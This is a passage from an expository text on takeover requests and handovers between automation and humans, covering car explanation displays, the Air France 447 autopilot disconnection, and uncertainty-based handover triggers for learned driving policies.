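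The increase in trust may even be a problem. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more, although it had missed a hazard in every event they rated. Perhaps they appreciated being able to see the mistake. But if the display led them to watch the road less, they would be less likely to notice the next mistake. A Level 3 driver watching a film would not be comparing the display with the road at all.

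Such displays also have to reflect what the car is acting on. Wang and colleagues drew the boxes and paths onto recorded video, so they could make a missing box mean a missed pedestrian. In a real car, one program might draw the boxes while another plans the path. The display could then show a box around a pedestrian whom the planning program had ignored, and reassure the driver when they needed to brake.

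### What a wrong reason teaches

If explanations teach drivers the system's limits, a wrong explanation will teach them a wrong limit. None of these experiments gave drivers false reasons and then tested what they learned, but Matsuo and colleagues' design shows what could happen.

Suppose the car had given fog as the reason for every request in the first nine drives, including the three drives in which the sharp curve was the real cause. There was always some fog, so drivers would have had little reason to doubt the message. A driver might conclude that the car can't cope with fog but has no trouble in clear weather. On the written test, this driver would score 8 out of 13, only one point below the median for drivers who were given no cause.

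The driver would be too cautious in thin fog, which would be somewhat inconvenient. The dangerous error would be to expect no trouble at a sharp curve in clear weather, where the car in the experiment failed to request a takeover. A driver given no reason might at least have remained unsure about curves.

Experience might correct the mistake. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, found that even drivers who began with incorrect ideas about an automated system developed realistic ones through use, though the more they had to relearn, the less they trusted and accepted it. But drivers have to meet the system's limits often enough to learn them. Someone who believes that the car can't drive in fog may switch the system off whenever fog appears, and so never discover that it would have worked. They would learn about the curve only by reaching one with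 the system on.

Drivers would probably remember a wrong reason better if the car explained it well and repeated it after each takeover. The method that worked best in the experiment could therefore do the most harm if the reasons were false. A questionnaire like the one Körber, Prasch and Bengler used would not detect this, because drivers who had learned the wrong limit could still feel that they understood the car.

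## How aircraft hand control back to pilots

An airliner's autopilot often disconnects without a prior request for the pilots to take over. An alarm sounds, and from that moment they are flying the aircraft. They have no set time to take over, unlike drivers, who get ten seconds under Regulation No. 157, but they are better placed in other ways. They train for autopilot failures, there are normally at least two of them, and in cruise they have about ten kilometres of air beneath them. But an aircraft can't pull over and stop, so it has no equivalent of a car's minimal-risk manoeuvre.

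Pilots can also take control whenever they choose. In the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight guidance system* requires a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on each control wheel, or its equivalent, within easy reach of each pilot. It is harder for pilots when the autopilot disconnects by itself, because they have to find out why while flying the aircraft.

### What makes an autopilot disconnect

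After an Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority, examined the A330's autopilot. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the A330 has three sources of speed and altitude data, which two guidance computers compare. Either computer can run the autopilot. If one source differs too much from the other two, the computers ignore it and the autopilot stays on. If two sources become invalid, the autopilot disconnects.

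Suppose the three speeds are 275, 273 and 97 knots. The computers can safely discard the 97. If the second speed then falls to 110 knots, the two remaining sources disagree, and comparing them can't show which is right.

Each source gets its speed from a Pitot probe, a small tube that faces forwards. Air flowing into the tube raises the pressure inside it, and the difference between this pressure and that of the surrounding air gives the speed. At high altitude, a probe can take in ice crystals faster than its heater can melt them. The pressure in the tube then falls, and so does the indicated speed. In BEA's example, the display would show 97 knots instead of 272. It would also show an altitude about 300 feet too low, because the computers use the speed to correct the altitude. The ice usually clears within a minute or two.

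A separate set of computers, the flight-control computers, turns the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. They normally use the middle one of the three speeds and reject any that differs too much from the others. If ice blocks two probes in the same way, however, they can reject the correct speed. They therefore also check whether the speed they are using has dropped by more than 30 knots in one second. The aircraft would have to decelerate at more than 1.5 g to slow down that fast, so such a drop is almost certainly a measurement error.

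These triggers are as explicit as those of a rule-based car, so engineers could have written a faithful message for each one.

### What the crew hears and sees

When an A330's autopilot disconnects by itself, the crew hears a "cavalry charge" alarm. A master warning light comes on, and a red message on a central screen shows that the autopilot is off. This screen, called the ECAM, lists faults and often the actions to take.

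The same disagreement between speeds can also disconnect the autothrust, which controls engine power. The thrust then stays locked at its last value, and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot takes over the thrust controls. Each pilot's main display also loses its flight director, a pair of crossbars that show which way to steer.

All these signals show that something has stopped working, but not why. Pilots also have to pick them out from any other alarms. The guidance that accompanies *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), divides cockpit alerts into warnings, time-critical warnings, cautions and advisories, and has separate rules for when several sounds occur at once.

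### Protections that disappear in steps

After an A330's autopilot disconnects, the flight-control computers still interpret every movement of the sidestick, the small joystick beside each pilot. They follow a set of rules called a control law, and as faults accumulate they switch to simpler laws with fewer protections.

The most important protection is against stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the oncoming air) becomes too large. Under the normal law, the computers limit this angle, so the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

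| Control law | Stick forwards or back | Stick sideways | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a load factor | Commands a rate of roll | Computers prevent it |
| Alternate 1 | Commands a load factor | Commands a rate of roll | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | Commands a load factor | Moves the surfaces directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | Warning only |

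The load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, which determines how sharply the aircraft curves upwards or downwards. When the stick commands a load factor, the computers keep the aircraft nearly level if the pilot does nothing, but when it moves the control surfaces directly, the pilot has to correct every disturbance.

When an aircraft switches to an alternate law, the message "PROT LOST" appears, although some protections remain. The BEA found that this made it hard for crews to identify exactly which protections they had lost.

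### How fast regulators expect pilots to react

A faulty autopilot can push an aircraft off its path before the pilot corrects it, so regulators have to assume how long a pilot will take to act. An older circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, allows three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second on a low approach. An A330 at cruising speed travels about 700 metres in three seconds. The allowance is shorter on approach presumably because pilots watch their instruments closely near the ground.

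The three seconds are close to the average takeover time in the driving studies, but the FAA counts them from the moment the pilot recognises the malfunction, which may be well after it began. The pilot may recognise it from an unexpected movement of the aircraft or the controls, or from a reliable warning. In its circular, the FAA considers the delays reasonable partly because procedures require at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times.

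Pilots can take much longer to recognize an autopilot fault than to react to it, and an allowance of three seconds after recognition doesn't cover that earlier delay. The Federal Register (1999) describes a 1991 incident in which the crew of an airliner cruising at about 31,000 feet noticed failure lights on the navigation system. They checked their other instruments and found the aircraft in a steep bank to the right. It lost about 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered. The investigation found that an autopilot fault could make an aircraft roll so slowly that the motion might be barely perceptible.

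The figures also measure only when a pilot acts, and a startled pilot may act quickly but wrongly. According to BEA, simulator training doesn't test this well because pilots more or less know which failures to expect. After the 2009 accident, EASA's test pilots recreated the blockage of several Pitot probes in an Airbus simulator. They knew what they were there to test, and they confirmed the failure's existing classification as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". BEA concluded that the accident did not support the assumptions about crew behaviour behind that classification.

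### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at about 35,000 feet in slight turbulence. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, and the measured speeds stopped agreeing.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust; the pilot flying says he has the controls |
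| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 13–20 s | He reads out messages from the ECAM |
| 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

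The pilot flying reacted about as fast as regulators assume, moving the stick after the aircraft had rolled 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds. But he moved it sideways almost from stop to stop and also pulled it back. His inputs had set off the stall warning by the fifth second, and pulling back raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds.

The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At that height, the engines can't provide enough power for such a climb, so the aircraft has to trade speed for height. If thrust and drag are in balance, an aircraft that climbs by a height h slows from v₁ to v₂, where

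v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a true airspeed of 461 knots, which BEA gives for an A330 in similar conditions, a climb of 3,000 feet reduces the speed to about 380 knots. Flight 447 climbed by about that much, and the extra drag from its raised nose slowed it further. In less than a minute, it had left its flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and angles in which it could fly safely.

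Flight 447 had plenty of height, but little room for error in its speed and angle of attack from the start. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the value that sets off the stall warning. By contrast, a driver who steers too hard on an empty motorway may have room to correct the mistake.

### The message that was missing

The guidance computers had detected that the speeds disagreed. The flight-control computers had detected a sudden drop in several of them, using a check designed to reveal blocked Pitot probes. The aircraft's computers therefore held the cause of the handover in a form that was easy to put into words.

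No message identified this cause for the crew. The ECAM displayed only the consequences: the autopilot and autothrust were off, and the aircraft had switched to alternate law. Messages replaced one another quickly as the software sorted them by priority, which made them harder to follow. BEA suggests that the pilots may have seen the messages as a series of further failures, and therefore as a much more complex problem than a loss of speed readings.

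Drivers in the simulated city did better when told the consequence of a failure than when told its cause, but airline crews need the cause because they respond to most faults by finding the right procedure. The procedure for this fault was titled "Unreliable airspeed indication". It would have given the crew a nose angle and a thrust setting that keep the aircraft level without any speed reading. To look it up, the crew first had to decide that unreliable airspeed was the problem.

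One of the messages may also have misled the crew because it gave a maximum speed but no minimum. A pilot without reliable speed readings might conclude that the main danger was flying too fast, and raise the nose to slow down. The maximum was correct, but a driver or pilot can draw the wrong conclusion from a true message if it leaves out more urgent information.

The ECAM gave the crew of flight 447 neither the reason for the takeover nor the actions to take, so it met neither part of Delseny and colleagues' standard for takeovers.

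### Instruments that pointed the wrong way

The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so the computers treat their readings as invalid when the measured speeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false stall warnings. But after flight 447 stalled, its measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still falling, which could have led the pilots to think it was no longer stalled.

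When the pilot flying pushed the stick forwards, which was the right response, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he appears to have reacted by pulling the stick back, and the warning stopped again. Anyone judging by the sound alone could have concluded that lowering the nose caused the problem.

The flight director may have added to the confusion. Its crossbars disappeared when the measured speeds disagreed and returned automatically when two sources agreed again. By then its mode had changed from holding altitude to climbing at 1,400 feet a minute, and a pilot busy with the controls could easily miss the small label showing the change. When the long stall warning began, the crossbars indicated that the nose should go slightly higher. BEA could not establish whether the pilot followed them, but argued that their return could have made them seem trustworthy.

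### Startle, training and teamwork

BEA lists several contributing factors, including the lack of a clear display of the speed inconsistencies and the startle effect. The pilot flying had been worried about the weather for some time, and the alarm seemed to confirm his fears. BEA considers surprise a normal reaction for any crew and uses it to explain why his first inputs were so abrupt.

It is harder to explain why he kept pulling back. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings. The blocked probes had also made the altitude display show a false drop of about 300 feet, and he may have wanted to regain that height. Before the alarm, he had repeatedly talked about climbing out of the cloud. He never told his colleague what he was trying to do, so investigators could not choose between these explanations.

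Neither co-pilot had trained in an aircraft for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. They had practised losing speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but the ECAM showed no messages in that exercise. It showed many during the real failure, so the situation did not resemble the one they had learned to recognise. Their stall exercises had taken place at low altitude, where an extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 5 knots, compared with about 25 knots in cruise.

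The two men also stopped working as a team. Each pilot has his own sidestick, and neither can easily see what the other is doing with his, especially at night. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but gave him no target nose angle or altitude. He then returned to the messages and tried to call the captain.

An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. BEA cites research in which people under a heavy workload miss alarms, particularly rare ones that contradict what they see. The pilots may instead have heard the warning and dismissed it. An A330 can't stall under the normal law, so a pilot who hadn't realized the law had changed might well have thought the alarm was false.

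The captain had even less information. He came back to an aircraft that was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and his colleagues told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything". He would have needed to ask what had happened and in what order, but the situation was too urgent. This matters for any plan to have fewer pilots in the cockpit during cruise, because a pilot who returns from rest has to build situation awareness from nothing, and a colleague struggling with the controls is unable to explain.

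### Whether a better message would have helped

The BEA compared reports and statements from 17 similar failures that did not end in a crash. These crews also found the situation hard to analyse, and they rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Some saw no point in it because they had no doubt that the speeds were wrong. Many considered the stall warning inconsistent with everything else. But some dealt with the nose angle and thrust first, which is close to what the procedure requires.

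This evidence suggests that other crews were confused in the same way as the crew of flight 447, so the design of the displays and the training deserve part of the blame. But a poor display alone isn't enough to bring down an aircraft, because other crews coped with much the same information.

The timing also limits what a message could have done. The pilot flying had set off the stall warning by the fifth second, probably before either co-pilot could have taken in any text. By the eleventh second, both had noticed without help that something was wrong with the speeds, so a message such as "Airspeeds disagree" would have repeated what they had just said.

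It could still have helped with the next step. The other co-pilot read the ECAM between the 13th and 20th seconds, and the aircraft did not enter its sustained stall until after the 46th. If the first line had given the airspeeds as the cause of the other failures, he might have stopped looking for further faults and called for the right procedure. That procedure also includes switching off the flight director, which would have removed one misleading instrument. It is hard to judge how likely this was, since other crews often didn't start the procedure even when they recognised a speed problem.

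### What the investigators recommended

BEA made 41 safety recommendations, many of them on training, rescue and flight recorders. Those on displays asked EASA to:

- study a dedicated warning for when a specific monitoring check is triggered, so that crews can understand the situation
- review whether the flight director should return without any action by the crew
- review the flight director's logic so that it disappears or gives suitable guidance during a stall warning
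- determine when a visual signal must accompany the sound of a stall warning
- review how the stall warning works when the measured speed is very low

BEA also asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an instrument that shows pilots the angle of attack. The A330 measured this angle and used it to trigger the stall warning, but did not display it directly to the pilots.

Most of these recommendations are for a study or review rather than a particular design. That may be sensible, since each new message competes with the others for the crew's attention. A warning that the airspeeds disagree would be most useful if it replaced the messages about consequences, or at least appeared above them.

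BEA also wanted training scenarios to include surprise. Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, manual flying at high altitude and approaches to a stall, and it replaced the Pitot probes on its A330s and A340s. BEA's investigations do not assign blame, but a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter in May 2026, according to a Reuters report published by Bernama, *Paris Appeals Court Finds Airbus, Air France Guilty Of Corporate Manslaughter* (2026).

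### Warning pilots before the autopilot reaches its limit

An autopilot can hide a growing problem by correcting for it. Suppose ice builds up on one wing and the aircraft starts to roll. The autopilot applies more and more opposite control to keep the wings level, so the pilots notice nothing. When it reaches the limit of the correction it can apply, it disconnects, and the aircraft rolls sharply just as the pilots take over.

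A later circular, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), covers alerts for this kind of danger under the heading "bark before bite". The bark warns the crew that the aircraft could soon move abruptly. In the example, it might be a message that the autopilot is holding the wings level with unusual effort. This would be aviation's closest equivalent to a car's takeover request, because it would give pilots time to put their hands on the controls and look at the right instrument.

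SKYbrary's *SE032*, a set of recommendations on autopilot design, includes the related idea that the aircraft should tell the crew if its response differs significantly from what the autopilot has commanded. The computers can measure this difference, so the message would be faithful even if nobody yet knew the cause. In the 1991 incident, it might have revealed the slow roll, unless the fault had also corrupted the command or the measurement.

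Under the same recommendations, the autopilot's internal checks should not switch it off while it is properly correcting a deviation. Designers face the same trade-off when they set a car's limits, but in an aircraft a needless disconnection may leave pilots flying by hand in turbulence. An early alert eases this trade-off because the autopilot can keep flying while the crew prepares.

A system can alert pilots early only if the problem develops slowly. On flight 447, the measured speeds showed the first disturbances about a second before the autopilot disconnected, so even a perfect alert based on them would have given the crew almost no time. A longer warning would have required information about the ice itself, but BEA found that the composition of clouds at that height was still poorly understood.

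### Handing over in stages

One way to avoid startling pilots with a sudden handover is to transfer control gradually and let the computers keep the parts they can still manage. The A330's control laws already do this to some extent. After the autopilot disconnected, the computers kept the aircraft close to level flight whenever the pilot left the stick alone, so he only had to control the roll, with moderate movements. A pilot who knew this could have spent the first few seconds gently levelling the wings and reading the instruments.

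The division of control may have made the pilot's task harder. The stick was more direct than usual when he moved it sideways but worked almost normally when he moved it forwards or back. BEA suggests that he may have had difficulty combining the two and used forceful movements for both. Because a gradual handover divides control, pilots need to be told which parts of the job are now theirs, and the "PROT LOST" message does not include that information.

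The thrust presented a similar problem. Seconds before the failure, the crew had chosen a slightly lower speed, and the autothrust had reduced power to reach it. When the autothrust disconnected, the thrust locked with fan speed at 84%, although level flight needed about 95%. The lock is meant to keep the aircraft steady during the handover, but here it held a temporary setting. The pilot flying released the lock within about 15 seconds.

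The computers also can't hold the aircraft level indefinitely. With too little thrust and no stall protection, an A330 in alternate law gradually slows until it stalls, even if nobody touches the stick. A staged handover gives pilots more time, but they still need to know what will go wrong if they wait too long.

Some autopilots disconnect when a pilot applies significant force to the controls, a design SKYbrary recommends. This lets the pilot act first and find the disconnection button later, but an accidental push could also disconnect the autopilot. The crew would then need a message identifying the pilot's own action as the cause.

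Handing control back to the autopilot also has to be safe. In December 2010, EASA told crews who had lost their speed readings not to reconnect the autopilot until the readings had been consistent with normal flight for 30 seconds, because it might otherwise pitch the aircraft suddenly up or down. The flight director on flight 447 could reappear after its sources had agreed for only about one second. That is weak evidence that the readings are right, since two blocked probes can give matching but wrong readings.

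## How learned policies decide to hand over

Engineers wrote down the conditions that disconnect an A330's autopilot, but a learned driving policy contains no such list. It takes in camera images and produces a path for the next few seconds, even in thick fog. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes several designs. Some networks calculate a single path, some score a set of candidate paths and pick the best, and others start with random noise and refine it into a path.

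The path a learned policy plans doesn't by itself show whether the car should be driving at all, so engineers have to add a trigger. Often the software starts a handover or some other safe response when an uncertainty score rises above a threshold.

### Computing a score and acting on it

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, take their score from a planner that rates 8,192 candidate paths. They draw a smaller sample of these paths and sort it into five groups by direction, from sharp left to sharp right. Then they add up the ratings in each group and divide by the total, which gives five shares s₁ to s₅ that sum to 1. The uncertainty score is the entropy of these shares:

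H = −Σ sᵢ log₂ sᵢ

The entropy ranges from zero, when one direction has all the ratings, to about 2.3 bits, when all five directions have equal shares. Without the grouping, a planner that clearly favoured going straight on could still have a high entropy, because its ratings would be spread over many nearly identical paths among the 8,192.

Sima and colleagues found that this score can identify situations where the planner will fail, and they suggest using it to alert human drivers. At one roundabout, the planner chose a left turn into oncoming traffic because that path had a high rating, even though similar paths had low ratings.

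The software may also require the score to stay high for a while, so that a brief spike doesn't trigger a handover. In a test described in *AutoAgent0* (2026), an uncertainty monitor intervened only if its warning lasted for three consecutive updates. When a pedestrian was in the lane, the warning didn't last that long, and the car hit them.

Once the trigger fires, the car can request a takeover, brake or switch to a safer path. Sima and colleagues tested the last option by replacing the planner's path with one of 20 generally safe ones whenever uncertainty was too high. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7 out of 100, but the score for making progress fell from 86.5 to 8.2. If a trigger this sensitive were used to request takeovers, the human would do most of the driving.

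Their preferred method adjusts the network during the drive to lower its entropy. This raised the overall driving score from 90.3 to 92.6, whereas the safe paths had cut it to 64.2. But engineers who also wanted entropy to trigger handovers would have to recheck the threshold, since low entropy could now reflect the adjustment rather than an easier road.

### Unfamiliar scenes and ambiguous ones

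Another way to get a score is to train several networks separately for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), for example, the score is the spread in the networks' confidence that an image contains a stop sign.

A network's uncertainty is called epistemic when its training data contained few scenes like the current one, and aleatoric when the scene itself allows more than one answer. For example, a pedestrian standing at the kerb may or may not step out, and training on many more such scenes might not help the network predict which will happen.

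An ensemble can partly separate the two. Suppose M networks each estimate the chance that braking is the right action. If network m gives a chance pₘ and the average is p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + D

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each network, and D is the part that comes from disagreement between them.

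| Chances given by five networks | Total | Within networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 0.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

In the first row, the average chance is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The entropy is about 0.469 bits for a chance of 0.9 or 0.1 and 1 bit for a chance of 0.5, so the average entropy within the networks is (4 × 0.469 + 1)/5, or about 0.58 bits. The remaining 0.42 bits come from disagreement between the networks.

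The total is also 1 bit in the second row, so a trigger based on the total would treat both scenes alike. But four of the networks in the first row make confident but conflicting predictions, which suggests an unfamiliar scene. In the second row, every network gives braking a 50% chance of being right. Engineers might respond to the first case by collecting more training data and to the second by making the car slow down earlier. The two cases also need different explanations, so an explanation based only on the total could easily be wrong.

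Total uncertainty is enough for some purposes. In *AutoHealth* (2026), wrong predictions had higher total uncertainty on average, so a clinician can send any prediction with a high total to a specialist. The specialist has less need to know why the software was uncertain because they examine the case afresh.

The third row is the more dangerous case. All five networks predict that braking is unnecessary, so both the total and the disagreement are low, but the networks could all be wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns engineering simulations, warns that networks that reach similar solutions in training agree closely even when they are inaccurate. Five networks trained on the same sunny roads might all miss the same pedestrian in low sun. A lack of disagreement also doesn't prove that a scene is ambiguous, because the networks could all give 0.5 for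 anything unfamiliar.

Disagreement can also arise for reasons unrelated to any hazard. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simulated car generated many possible paths at each moment. The paths mostly diverged when the car was dealing with other road users, and they diverged in speed before a collision. They also diverged sideways when they extended past the end of the car's route instructions. If this sideways divergence had triggered a handover, the driver might have looked up and found nothing wrong.

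*DRARL* (2025) tests for unfamiliar behaviour more directly to find out why a car disengaged. The software generates 1,000 possible next states for each road user, fits a probability distribution to them and flags any actual behaviour with a probability below 0.01%. In one case, a pedestrian who had seemed likely to give way sped up instead. On average, only one sample in 10,000 would be that unusual, so with 1,000 samples the result depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

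### Networks trained to predict failure

A planner's confidence doesn't always indicate whether its path is safe, so some researchers train a second network to predict failures directly. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) leave the planner unchanged and feed its internal data into a small network called RiskMonitor. They train it on examples in which the planned path did or did not overlap another road user. The better of its two versions also uses the positions of other road users relative to the planned path.

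On recorded drives from real roads, this version could detect half of the collisions while 46.5% to 63.1% of its alarms were correct, depending on the planner. The collisions were hypothetical, between a planned path and the recorded movements of other road users. RiskMonitor was better than an ensemble at ranking risky plans above safe ones.

In a simulator built around dangerous situations, 95% of RiskMonitor's alarms were correct when it caught half of the collisions. But about half of the test cases ended in a collision, so a high share of correct alarms was relatively easy to achieve. The figures imply false alarms in about 2.7% of safe cases. If only one case in 1,000 ended in a collision, the same monitor would raise about 53 false alarms for every correct one.

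When RiskMonitor's alarms triggered braking to a stop in simulation, the UniAD planner's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. This required no human action, which matters because such monitors often give little warning.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured how little. (This is a different Liang from the researcher who studied time budgets.) Their monitor looks at the numbers a policy uses internally to represent other road users, the car's own plan and the layout of the road. It gives each item n a risk value ℓₙ and combines the N values into one score:

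g = ln((1/N) Σ exp(ℓₙ)), risk = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

This formula gives extra weight to the largest values, so one dangerous pedestrian still raises the risk noticeably among dozens of harmless cars. If 49 cars each have a value of −4 and one pedestrian has a value of 3, the formula gives a risk of about 0.30, whereas a plain average of the values would give a risk of about 0.02.

Liang and colleagues trained the monitor to recognise the last two seconds before a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route. They tested it in simulation with three driving policies and set the threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of the moments that did not lead to a failure.

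| Driving policy | Failures caught | Average warning, with misses counted as zero | Approximate warning when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 0.70 s | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 1.12 s | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 71% | 1.23 s | 1.7 s |

In the earlier log-normal example, nearly three-quarters of drivers would not yet have acted after 1.7 seconds. A monitor like this could trigger emergency braking, but it couldn't give someone watching a film enough time to take over. The true warning time may be somewhat longer, because the test ignored any alarm more than two seconds before the failure. When Liang and colleagues extended the limit to three seconds, the average warning time for UniAD rose to 1.71 seconds, with misses still counted as zero.

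A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for a takeover request, because it would mean up to three minutes of alarms in an hour of safe driving. Liang and colleagues set the alarm threshold for this rate using the test routes themselves, which a carmaker couldn't do. When they set it beforehand and moved to new routes, the monitor caught 50% to 72% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% to 6.4%. A simpler monitor, which only checked whether the car's recent plans were consistent, caught about as many of DriveTransformer's failures but warned slightly later.

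These comparisons depend on how researchers treat missed failures. If they averaged warning time over caught failures only, a monitor could score well by catching just the obvious ones. *ReAP* (2026), which deals with learned robot policies, also penalises misses by treating each one as an alarm at the end of the run. Its main measure penalises false alarms as well, because a monitor that sounded constantly would otherwise always seem to warn earliest.

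Fewer results come from real roads. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of drivers using Level 2 systems and trained models to predict whether a driver would take over within three seconds. The test set contained 1,793 takeovers. With one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28% of them, but its inputs included the driver's steering and pedal use, and it was mostly detecting takeovers that had already begun. Without those inputs, and at least a second before the driver acted, no model caught more than 2%.

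The driving software in most of the recordings, openpilot, also predicts its own disengagements. Its predictions scored 0.293, where guessing would score about 0.12. A model built by Wang and colleagues scored 0.771 on the same data, again using the driver's inputs. The comparison covered only five test routes.

Drivers started at least 92.5% of the takeovers, so these results don't show how well a car can predict its own failures. A driver may brake because the car is about to make a mistake or because they want to turn off for petrol, and the road ahead may contain no sign of the second reason.

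### Choosing the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold from recorded drives so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. Suppose engineers have n drives that the policy completed safely and note the highest uncertainty score in each. They decide what share α of safe drives may have a false alarm, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold T is then

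T = the k-th lowest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 drives and α = 0.05, T is the 95th lowest score. For a new safe drive with a highest score S, the guarantee is

P(S ≤ T) ≥ 1 − α

so at most 5% of new safe drives should set off a handover. The reasoning is simple. If the new drive comes from the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no higher than T. The engineers need not assume anything about how the network works.

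This version limits false alarms, but missing a failure is the more serious error. To limit the miss rate to α, engineers can score n drives on which the policy failed and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k = α(n + 1), rounded down. To miss no more than one failure in 1,000, they need at least 999 recorded failures. The guarantee holds even for a useless score, because the threshold drops until nearly every drive sets off a handover.

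*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses conformal prediction to find a cautious lower limit for the gap between the car and other road users. It treats each driving session as a single case because successive moments in a session are not independent. Its guarantee also requires the car to choose paths the same way in use as during calibration, so engineers would have to recalibrate if a software update changed how it chose them.

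Even under the right conditions, the guarantee applies only on average. Suppose 90% of failures happen by day and 10% at night, and a monitor misses 2% of daytime failures and 32% of nighttime failures. It misses 5% overall, so it meets a 5% limit, but someone who drives mostly at night gets far less protection.

The guarantee fails when road conditions differ from the calibration data, because a new score is no longer equally likely to take every place in the ranking. These are also the conditions in which a driver most needs the warning. If engineers calibrate in summer and the car then drives through November fog, the fog may raise the scores on safe drives, and the car will then hand over far more often than they intended. If low sun hides a pedestrian so completely that the network's confidence stays high, scores before failures will be lower than in the calibration data, and the car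 will miss more failures.

Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the guarantees "collapse" once such a shift occurs. Their remedy includes a generative network and robust conformal prediction, which adds a margin for differences between the generated data and the real data. They tested it in a simulator with several kinds of shift. In general, a robust guarantee holds only if the difference stays within the limit the engineers allowed for, and that difference is hard to estimate for conditions nobody has recorded.

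### Policies trained to defer

Engineers could also give the policy an extra action, "hand over", and let it learn when to use it. Researchers call this learning to defer. Training would penalize a crash heavily and each interruption lightly, so the policy would learn to hand over when a human would do better by enough to justify the interruption. In principle this is better than a threshold on uncertainty, because a scene that is hard for the network, such as dense fog, may be just as hard for a person.

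Training is difficult because it requires information about what would have happened with the other choice. If the car kept driving, the recording doesn't show how the driver would have managed, and if the driver took over, it doesn't show whether the car would have crashed.

A simulator can supply some of the missing cases. In *TakeAD* (2025), a rule-based program runs alongside the learned policy and takes control when, for example, it detects a likely collision. *TakeAD* uses these examples to improve the driving policy, but similar data could also teach a policy to defer. Unlike a distracted person, the program needs no time to return its attention to the road, so a policy that learned to defer to it would probably hand over too late for a human.

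Learning to defer would also make the trigger harder to explain, because the policy would have no separate score or threshold to record. The only thing to record would be that the policy ranked "hand over" above the other actions.

### Checking the planned path from outside

Software can also check the path itself, without measuring the policy's uncertainty. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, use such a check to estimate how often a pavement delivery robot needs human help. It starts by drawing the robot's predicted path, at the robot's full width, onto the image from the front camera. Another network marks the parts of the image that the robot can't drive through, such as walls and other obstacles. The software flags a takeover if

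(pixels in both areas) / (pixels in the path) > 0.1

This trigger comes with a fairly clear reason, such as "14% of the path is blocked", even if nobody can explain why the policy chose that path. The reason still depends on the second network marking the obstacles correctly.

The threshold also doesn't measure how much of the path's length is blocked, because nearby ground fills more of a camera image than distant ground. Suppose the visible path runs along flat ground from 1 metre to 5 metres ahead of the camera. The number of path pixels beyond a distance z is proportional to 1/z² − 1/5². By this formula, a wall across the path would cover 10% of the path's pixels only once it was about 2.7 metres away and already blocked more than half of the path's length. That may be soon enough for a slow robot, but a car would need a different measure.

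Ma and colleagues added a second test, in which a vision-language model compares the predicted path with the one a human operator drove and flags a takeover if the robot would, for example, take a wrong turn. This test works only on recordings, because a live drive has no human path to compare with. They used both tests to compare ways of controlling the robot, and found that the software flagged takeovers more than 44% less often when people gave the robot high-level instructions. People watching the robot did not make these takeover decisions.

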